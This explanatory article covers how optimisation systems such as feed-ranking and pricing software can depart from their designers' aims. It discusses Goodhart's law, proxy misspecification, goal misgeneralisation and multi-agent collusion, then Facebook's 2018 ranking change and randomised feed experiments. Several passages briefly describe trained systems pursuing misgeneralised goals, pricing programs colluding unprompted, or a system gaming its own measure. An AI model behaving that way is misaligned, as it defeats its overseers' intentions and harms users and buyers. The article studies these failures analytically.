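# How automated optimisation systems influence political and economic outcomes

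## What a computed objective is and how its results can depart from what people wanted

An automated optimisation system is a computer program that chooses among options to make one computed number, its objective, as large or as small as possible. The objective might be expected clicks, rental income or the cost of carrying out a trade. Social networks use these systems to order posts, landlords and shops to set prices, trading firms to place orders, and hospitals and public agencies to decide who gets extra help or whom to investigate. The deployer is the company, agency or person that uses the system and can change its objective. Deployers often build their own systems, but a landlord who subscribes to pricing software is using a system that someone else designed.

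Critics hold that automated optimisation systems have changed political and economic outcomes, sometimes against their designers' wishes. "The algorithm did it" can describe at least four different situations, and in some of them the system did what its designers asked and they were content with the result.

### How a program makes a number large

Many of these systems work by prediction. For a hotel with one room left on Saturday, a pricing program might use a statistical model fitted to past bookings to estimate a 60% chance of selling the room at £100, 55% at £120 and 35% at £150. The program multiplies each price by its chance of sale, gets expected revenues of £60, £66 and £52.50, and posts £120. A social media feed ranks posts in a similar way. It estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post (recorded actions usually called engagement), combines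 these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring post at the top.

The other method is training by reward, or reinforcement learning. The program starts with more or less arbitrary behaviour. Each time it acts, it receives a score, and an adjustment procedure makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. After enough rounds, its behaviour scores well. Once in use, the program need not compute the objective at all; it continues to behave in ways that raised the score during training. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that engineers too readily assume a trained system satisfies its training objective. It almost never does exactly, because the training data are finite, the model has a limited size, and training stops before it reaches the best possible solution.

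Plenty of software does not optimise anything. A feed that puts the newest post first, or a hotel that adds £20 on Saturdays, applies a rule that somebody wrote down, and keeps applying it whatever happens to clicks or bookings. Anyone who reads the rule can tell what the program will do. An optimiser's behaviour depends on what raises the measure it was given, which can include methods its designers never thought of. If angry posts hold attention, a feed that optimises for attention will fill with them, even if nobody told it to favour anger. The distinction is not sharp, because a company that tries twenty fixed rules and keeps the one with the most clicks is also optimising, with people doing the comparing.

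### When the number stands in for something else

What people want from a feed or a welfare office is usually hard to measure, so designers use a measurable proxy instead. Clicks stand in for interest, and past spending on a patient might stand in for how ill the patient is. The choice is often sensible, because the proxy does correlate with what people want. But that correlation was observed when nobody was trying to change either quantity, so it may not hold once a system optimises the proxy.

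The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a blunter version, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A small example shows how this can happen without a malfunction. Suppose a platform divides 10 units of space between posts that people react to, which get x units, and posts that inform them, which get y units. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each further unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only x. The platform starts at x = 2, and a program begins to raise the proxy.

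| x (the proxy) | y | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The program raises the true value until the split is even, and an analyst who had records only from that stretch would report that proxy and value rise together. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers the true value. At x = 8, the proxy has quadrupled and the true value is back at its starting level. The last step, from 9 to 10, does the most harm, lowering the true value by 0.84, several times what the first step gained. This pattern results from diminishing returns. If the true value were simply x + y, shifting space from one to the other would not change it.

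Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, gives a machine a proxy that mentions only some of them, and lives under a resource limit, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the optimisation settles anywhere, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If, besides, returns diminish in the right way and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person ends up worse off than any level one cares to name. (In the square-root example y cannot go below zero, which is why the damage stops at 3.16.)

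Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum for the proxy is about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimisation step by step, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

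The theorem assumes that someone sets the objective once and never revises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that improvement is guaranteed if the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, always naming the attributes that currently matter most, and if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. This guarantee holds until those attributes matter about equally. The exception is probably the most important part of the result for real companies, because they revise their objectives all the time. Any assessment of an actual system therefore has to consider whether the deployer noticed the harm, how quickly, and whether it cared to act. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a fixed objective over outcomes tends towards catastrophe once a system is capable enough, though they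 grant that most known failures are benign and that changing the objective typically fixes them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a list by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four other ways proxies can fail. First, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players who are not the best ones, because height and skill are only partly correlated. Second, heavy optimisation can push into a range where the old correlation no longer exists, which is roughly what happens in the square-root example after x = 5. Third, proxy and goal may have a common cause without either affecting the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative, where rewarding length yields longer answers that are no better. Fourth, the measure can be deliberately manipulated by the system itself or, more familiarly,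 by people who have worked out what raises the score.

Goodhart's law does not hold in every case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the best policy for a proxy need not be the best policy for the target, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the measure as the goal plus an error, and hard optimisation as selecting only cases where the measure exceeds a very high threshold. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero. The paper calls this case benign. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance,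 raising the threshold by one unit raises the goal by about 0.8 units.

The result is different when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score then most likely reflects an extremely large error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to occur when the value of the goal is low, and pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum. Empirical research is needed to determine which of these cases a given feed or pricing program resembles, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for such studies.

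### Four situations that look alike

Goal divergence is any gap between a system's results and what its designers or deployer wanted. Harm done by an automated system often involves no such gap, though people tend to assume one.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarization. His objective was misspecified because it left out part of what he wanted. In the second, Mark builds the same recommender, learns that polarization has risen steeply, and does not change course. The system now works as its deployer intends but harms everyone else. Economists call such harm an externality, like the smoke from a factory.

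The two cases differ only in what Mark wanted. The objective, the posts and the polarization could be identical in both, so inspecting the code cannot show which case applies. A single system can also move from one case to the other. Mark may be surprised by the polarization in January, but if he has read the internal study by March and leaves the objective alone, it is hard to keep saying the result happened against his will.

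Researchers disagree here partly because they use "aligned" to mean different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several of these meanings. In one, a system does what its developers intend; in another, it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is aligned in the first sense but may not be in the second. Korinek and Balwit add that society should not try to eliminate every externality, since a system may do enough good to justify some harm to bystanders, but they object to leaving that harm out of the calculation.

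Harm can also come from networks of systems that each work as intended, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a driving simulation in which two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Versions without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, while the trained pair failed in 31. Each trained model followed the convention it had learned, which left the emergency vehicle stuck between them.

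Whether this defeats anyone's intention depends on how broadly one defines the intention. Each designer got the driving behaviour they had trained for, but none wanted a blocked ambulance. Hammond and colleagues also count collusion as a failure, meaning cooperation between systems that ought to compete. In a market, collusion that nobody chose may suit every seller very well, though buyers would object.

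The remaining situation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which the only points were 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the program, which had learned to go right, ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as ever. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the program much more likely to go for it.

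Goal misgeneralisation also defeats the designers' intention, but it can happen even when the objective is specified correctly, as Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The system's score can help tell this fault from a misspecified objective. A system with a misspecified objective scores well while its designers are unhappy with the results, whereas a system that has misgeneralised scores badly on the measure it was trained to raise. The test is not foolproof, because an imperfect specification can also generalise badly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, and then both faults are present. Still, if a platform's system was trained to raise engagement and engagement went up, misgeneralisation is a poor first guess at what went wrong.

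### What the claim requires

The claim that a feed made a country's politics more hostile without its designers meaning it to is correct only if four things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

First, the system must have selected for hostility, meaning that hostile posts reached more people than they would have under a stated alternative. Whether it did depends on the alternative, because a ranked feed may carry more hostility than a chronological feed but less than one its users would have put together themselves.

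Next, the selection must have had an effect outside the system, by changing what people do, think or pay. This is hard to show, because a feed full of football may reflect a user's existing interest in football or may have created it. Maier and colleagues cite recommenders as the standard example of a system whose output alters the behaviour it is predicting. Past clicks shape the next selection, which shapes the next clicks, so usage records alone are not enough to separate taste from influence. A system can also select strongly for something without persuading anyone.

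The change must then be large enough to matter in aggregate. Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of the outcome across people, so an effect of 0.01 moves the average person by a hundredth of that spread. Even a small effect can matter. If a feed shifted one voter in a thousand towards the same party in an electorate of ten million, that would be 10,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close election. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, so a feed that pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right could leave the vote unchanged while making people angrier. Whether to subtract opposing shifts or add them together therefore depends on whether the claim is about votes or anger.

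Finally, the outcome must have been unintended. As Mark's case shows, whether it was unintended at a particular date depends on what people were trying to do, what they knew, and what they did once they knew it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which users get an altered system and which keep the ordinary one. With enough users, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their later behaviour or opinions is an effect of the alteration. This is the most direct way to test whether selection changed people, but it can miss effects that depend on scale. When researchers alter the feeds of a few thousand users, politicians and newspapers keep writing for everybody else's feed, so any effect the system has through what they write reaches both groups equally and the comparison misses it. Finding no effect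 over three months is also weak evidence about the effect over ten years.

When a company changes a system for everyone on the same day, a before-and-after comparison includes how authors and sellers respond, but also everything else that happened in that period, such as an election or a rise in interest rates. A comparison group that didn't experience the change helps separate its effect from those other events. If prices rose 8% where landlords adopted a program and 5% in similar places where they did not, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, assuming prices would have risen equally in both without the program. Much of the argument over such studies is rightly about that assumption, because adopters usually differ from non-adopters in other ways that affect prices.

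Leaked or court-disclosed documents are the best evidence of what a company intended. They can show what number the company computed, who warned whom, and whether anybody changed anything as a result. They are weaker evidence of effects, because a company can believe it is causing harm and be wrong. An employee's claim in a memo that the feed is making people angrier is only as reliable as the study behind it, and people who leak files choose which ones to leak.

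Simulations let researchers build a small artificial world, switch one part on or off, and run it thousands of times. They can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, for example that two pricing programs of a certain design end up at high prices without being told to, but not that the same thing happened in a real market, where the programs, the customers and the number of competitors all differ. The coin game and the stranded ambulance both come from simulations. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Until those studies exist, a simulated result is a reason to investigate a market or a platform, but the size of any effect there still has to be measured.

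## Facebook's 2018 ranking formula and the parties that adapted to it

Facebook's News Feed, the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the site, is an unusually well-documented case of a company changing an objective and other people adapting. In January 2018 the company reorganised the feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists one on this change, titled "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

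### Two reasons for a new objective

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was less good for people than interacting with others. Product managers' goal changed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

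*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article on the internal documents, reported that Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Users' posts about their own lives had been declining for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to believe that video and other professional material was probably part of the problem. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

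Both motives may have been sincere, and they would lead to the same feed as long as the interactions that keep people coming back also do them good. Commercially, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had gone down, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The evidence on well-being was less encouraging. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but when Facebook's data scientists surveyed people repeatedly that summer, many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped.

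### What earned points

Facebook measured success by giving each interaction points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The following comparison of two invented posts leaves out the multipliers.

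| Interaction | Points each | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 400 | 50 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **Score** | | **700** | **1,150** |

Post B has fewer than a third as many interactions as post A but scores over 60% more. Its 30 comments add 900 points, whether the commenters are comforting a bereaved friend or insulting each other.

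The points count past interactions, whereas the ranking relied on predicted ones. The Washington Post, using the same documents, reported that the process gave heavy weight to the probability that a post would produce a like, an emoji or a comment. Suppose the ranking used the weights above, and the program estimates that a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. Post A's expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. For post B, the program estimates a 3% chance of a like, 2% of an angry reaction and 3% of a significant comment, which gives 0.03 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.03. Post B ranks higher, even though the user is much more likely to like A than to respond to B in any way.

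### Publishers and parties change what they post

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The site's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

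BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell 46% over the same period, which suggests that the formula did not help every divisive publisher.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up the complaints they had heard from political parties on a trip to Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they "try not to" make them, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had even shifted their policy positions to do better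 on the platform.

These accounts all come from the parties themselves, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame Facebook for it. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output. The Washington Post published an analysis of Polish parties' public posts by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, which could check the parties' account only in part. Negative posts did become more likely to attract large numbers of shares after 2018, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, while much of the negative campaigning happened elsewhere, and the unnamed party may have been neither of these two. His data are stronger evidence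 that attacks spread more widely after 2018 than that parties responded by attacking more.

Campaigners' self-reports are better evidence of what they believed than of what Facebook's formula rewarded. A campaign manager who thinks Facebook rewards attacks has a reason to attack, even if the belief is wrong.

### From an unforeseen effect to a tolerated one

James Barnes, a Facebook employee until 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. On his account, the hostility of 2018 resulted from a misspecified objective, but that explanation fits less well by 2020.

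In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He wrote that political operatives and publishers were relying more on negativity and sensationalism because the new ranking favoured reshares. His colleagues later focused on a component of the ranking called "downstream MSI". Suppose Maria follows a party's page. Downstream MSI raised the party's post in her feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares, such as friends of her friends, would comment on it or share it. If Maria was equally likely to respond to two posts, the one predicted to get more of these later comments and shares ranked higher.

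Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook did so for those categories in spring 2020 and was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other kinds of content. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. She reported that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI partly as a stand-in for users' well-being, and staff now had to correct its side effects without lowering it.

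Facebook did apply the fix to civic content, although people often retell this episode as a refusal to fix political posts. Zuckerberg resisted extending it to everything else, which may well have included a good deal of quarrelsome material such as BuzzFeed's list. He had heard what the component did and made any wider fix conditional on engagement. That put him close to the position of Korinek and Balwit's imaginary developer, who learns of the harm and leaves the objective unchanged. From that point on, one could fairly blame the company rather than the algorithm.

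Facebook also lowered the weight of an angry reaction in stages, from 5 points to 0 by October 2020. In the worked example, this would lower post B's score by 200 points, but B would still beat A by 950 to 700 because most of its score comes from comments. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

Besides engagement, Facebook considered how conservatives would react to changes. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that this concern stopped some changes. The company has denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. Some employees thought reform was in Facebook's commercial interest. They compared outrage to fast food, whose "short-term value is not worth the long-term cost".

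Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with them. In a longer statement carried in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said that research shows meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people than the alternative, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The statement does not answer the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the formula encouraged hostile posts. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that Facebook deliberately pushed anger for profit, since advertisers do not want to appear beside angry posts. That may be true, but Stepanov's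 memo describes a reluctance to give up engagement to reduce a known harm.

### Party posts in Europe and the United States

If the parties' accounts are right, campaigning on Facebook should have become more negative after 2018. In Europe it did, but only slightly. Coders read 14,293 posts that more than a hundred parties in twelve countries, including Poland and Spain, published in the two weeks before the European elections of 2014 and 2019. The share of posts appealing to fear or anger rose from 4.7% to 8%, and the share attacking opponents rose from 5% to 7%. Even the 2019 figures are far below the Polish team's 80%, although the team may have defined "negative" more loosely.

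The response to these posts changed too. In 2014 attacks on opponents had no statistically detectable advantage over otherwise similar posts, but in 2019 they drew about 26% more shares and 29% more comments, as one would expect if the formula had made attacks more effective. But posts that were dramatised or appealed to fear and anger already drew extra shares in 2014, more than three years before the formula existed.

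A comparison of two elections five years apart cannot separate the formula's effect from the effects of other changes in between, such as the refugee crisis of 2015 or Facebook's introduction of emoji reactions in 2016. The formula applied in all twelve countries, so none can serve as a comparison group. The pattern across parties is also only suggestive. Conservative parties, which had hardly used such methods in 2014, accounted for much of the increase, while nationalist parties, which had used them most, changed little. Mainstream politicians may have learned what the ranking promoted, or they may have copied rivals who were winning votes.

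*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) has something closer to a comparison group, because it covers local US parties' posts on both Facebook and Twitter. In autumn 2018, engagement with local Republican parties rose sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. According to UPI, Facebook users shared local Republican parties' posts 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019 and local Democratic parties' posts 800,659 times, although the Democratic parties posted more often. A year earlier, the Democratic posts had been ahead by nearly 50%.

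The Twitter data make a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, as long as such a surge would have appeared on both sites. However, the six months in which Democratic posts were ahead came after Facebook announced its formula in January 2018. Either the formula took effect slowly or something else happened that autumn, when the country also held midterm elections. Reuning and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that ranking changes led to the doubling.

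Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding "implausible" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. It argued that the new ranking had reduced public content, including posts by parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first point is weak, because a formula can reduce party posts overall and still favour one party's posts over another's, but the second is harder to dismiss. The number of shares shows who gained an audience, but not whether local parties became more hostile to get one.

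### What readers clicked

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) examined how American users responded to 6.27 million news links between January 2017 and December 2020. The researchers placed 1,231 news sites on a scale from most liberal to most conservative, then calculated the average position of the sites that liberal and conservative users clicked on each month. The distance between the two averages measures how far apart the political leanings of the two groups' news sources were. Around the 2018 change, engagement began to rise after a year of decline, the distance widened moderately, and low-quality sites gained a larger share of clicks. The distance then narrowed gradually until early 2020.

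They suggest a mechanism for the widening in 2018. Users with strong political leanings read more extreme sites than moderates do, and they comment and react angrily more often per post they see. A formula that weights comments heavily therefore ranks the posts these users comment on higher, which brings those posts more viewers and more comments. This loop can make a feed more extreme without changing anyone's opinions.

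The second shift in the data is harder to explain. Early in 2020 Facebook appears to have reduced the weight of reshares to limit toxic and low-quality posts. Engagement fell, but the distance between liberal and conservative news diets grew by more than in 2018. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that commenting varies more with political leaning than resharing does, so a cut to reshares could have made comments relatively more influential. That is possible, but it would mean that opposite changes to the formula had the same result, so it needs a separate test. The pandemic also began in the probable month of the update, and the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A small group of very active users may account for much of the pattern. Clicks are also a poor measure of how people feel towards the other side, which an experiment on Facebook users in 2020 measured directly.

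### How much ranking controls, and whether editors respond

Facebook's later treatment of news is stronger evidence of what a ranking change can do. The company began testing a reduction in political and news content in February 2021, applied it worldwide in July 2022 and increased it in 2023. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations with posts by 21 other pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to the average news post fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose. The news organisations kept posting about as often as before.

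Reactions to news and to the other pages had moved roughly in parallel until 2021, which suggests they would have continued to without the policy. The drop was also far larger than anything the researchers found around 2018. They counted reactions rather than views, so the fall in views could be larger or smaller than 78%.

After Meta announced the end of the policy in January 2025, average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193. Reactions increased for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for the highest-quality ones. This rise is less clear evidence of the policy's effect than the earlier fall, because it coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second presidency.

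None of this shows that publishers changed what they wrote. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) tested whether they did by comparing print and online headlines for the same articles in major US newspapers. Print headlines are a useful baseline because nobody writes them for Facebook. Shen scored each headline's slant by how much more often one party's members of Congress used its phrases than the other's. For one New York Times article, the online headline referred to a "4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and the print headline to a "Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act". The online version scored 7.17 towards the Democratic side and the print version zero, so the measure is evidently sensitive to small differences in wording.

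On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in the feed. Shen compared the three weeks before with the three weeks after. Each extra unit of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.71 more units of distance between the print and online versions before the announcement, and about 0.41 after it. The emotional tone of the headlines did not change in the same way. Average views per post fell by about 27%, but readers who saw a post were as likely to engage with it as before, which suggests that the ranking had changed and readers' tastes had not. Shen found no comparable effect when repeating the test on randomly chosen dates without an announcement.

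This is better evidence that publishers adapt to the ranking than the complaints of parties or BuzzFeed, because it relies on what editors did and has a baseline for each article. The online headlines became more like the print ones, but not necessarily more moderate. In another of Shen's tests, stories with strongly slanted print headlines got more slanted headlines online after the announcement, relative to other stories. Editors seem to have done less rewriting for Facebook, and some of their earlier rewriting had apparently toned headlines down.

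Shen also built a mathematical model of readers, ranking and newspapers, and estimated that Facebook's ranking had nearly tripled the return on slant compared with what readers' own preferences would have produced. In the model, removing this amplification eliminates about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that newspapers choose slant to win views and engagement, and they are less certain than the comparison of headlines.

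### How Facebook ranks political posts in 2026

By April 2023, Meta said it was moving away from engagement and towards the results of user surveys. It changed course again in January 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that the company would recommend more political posts based on "personalized signals" and give people more control over how many they saw. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, sets out a policy of treating political posts more like other content. Facebook has therefore dropped the general demotion of politics that it introduced after 2021.

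Facebook's ranking can no longer be written down as a short table of points, if it ever could. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, several machine learning models together order posts from the people, pages and groups a user is connected to, and the models and the signals they use change frequently. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, picks suggested posts, including some from pages and groups the user may not follow. This gives parties a way to reach people who never chose to hear from them.

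Since October 2026, users have also been able to tell Facebook in ordinary language what they want to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt through which people add or remove interests. *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (Postoria, 2026), a guide for marketers, explains that language models interpret these requests alongside existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Someone who asks for less politics but writes long comments under political posts therefore gives the system conflicting information. The guide also notes that Meta's announcement gave no formula for how much weight a request receives.

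## Experiments that switched feed algorithms on and off

Two groups of researchers tested whether a ranked feed changes the people who read it, a question that party posts and leaked memos cannot settle. They randomly assigned people to a ranked feed or a chronological one. One group worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and found no change in political attitudes. The other studied X, formerly Twitter, in 2023 without the company's help. It found that opinions changed among people who moved onto the ranked feed, but not among those who moved off it.

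### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In August 2020 Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American adults' Facebook and Instagram feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned those who agreed to take part either to the usual ranked feed or to one that put the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. Participants received five surveys and shared records of their activity on the platforms. The researchers weighted participants by characteristics such as predicted ideology and number of friends, so that the results would represent users in general. They predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, but also knowledge of the campaign and political participation, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research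 Studies*.

People evidently preferred the ranked feed. With the chronological feed, they spent much less time on both platforms, and liked, commented and reshared less. On Facebook, 48.1% of the posts in the chronological feed came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the ranked one. The share from sources on the other side was also lower, at 18.7% compared with 20.7%, because more posts came from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The chronological feed contained more political content on both platforms.

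On Facebook, switching users from the ranked feed to a chronological one reduced uncivil posts by almost half, so the ranked feed did favour incivility by comparison, as its critics suspected. But the switch also increased posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Each kind made up only about 3% of what users of the ranked feed saw.

None of this had a detectable effect on attitudes. The main measure was affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one, with warmth usually rated from 0 to 100. It did not change significantly, nor did polarization over issues, political knowledge or self-reported participation. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts, or cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no significant change in polarization.

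### How large an effect the study could have missed

Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves*, 2023). Cunningham (2023) objected that almost nobody discussing the experiments had said how big a modest effect would be. The 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimates. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over the past 40 years. An effect of 0.03 would be small by comparison, but it would come from changing one person's feed for about six weeks, the average time before participants answered the attitude questions. Their friends, and the people those friends interacted with, still had ranked feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction,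 and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the experiment therefore could not capture any effect that ranking has by changing what people post.

Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, and that the results are therefore consistent with social media having caused the entire rise. But 20 times 0.03 is 0.6, a little over half of the 1.1 rise. The results are still far from ruling out a modest effect. Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause, but for reasons unrelated to the experiments. American polarization was growing for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same platforms show no similar rise.

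### The emergency changes of November 2020

While the experiment ran, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election, intended to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months.

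The emergency measures may explain part of the gap that Guess and colleagues reported between the two feeds. They found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the two-thirds rise from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 78 without them, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The measures probably did not apply throughout, since the experiment began 40 days before the election. If they applied only in the last 50 days, the ranked feed's number would have been 68 without them, and the gap about 32%.

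By this rough estimate, ordinary ranking still showed people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed would have, but the difference was smaller than the published figure. The calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy". Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by users with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false claims after the election might have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the correction should be larger.

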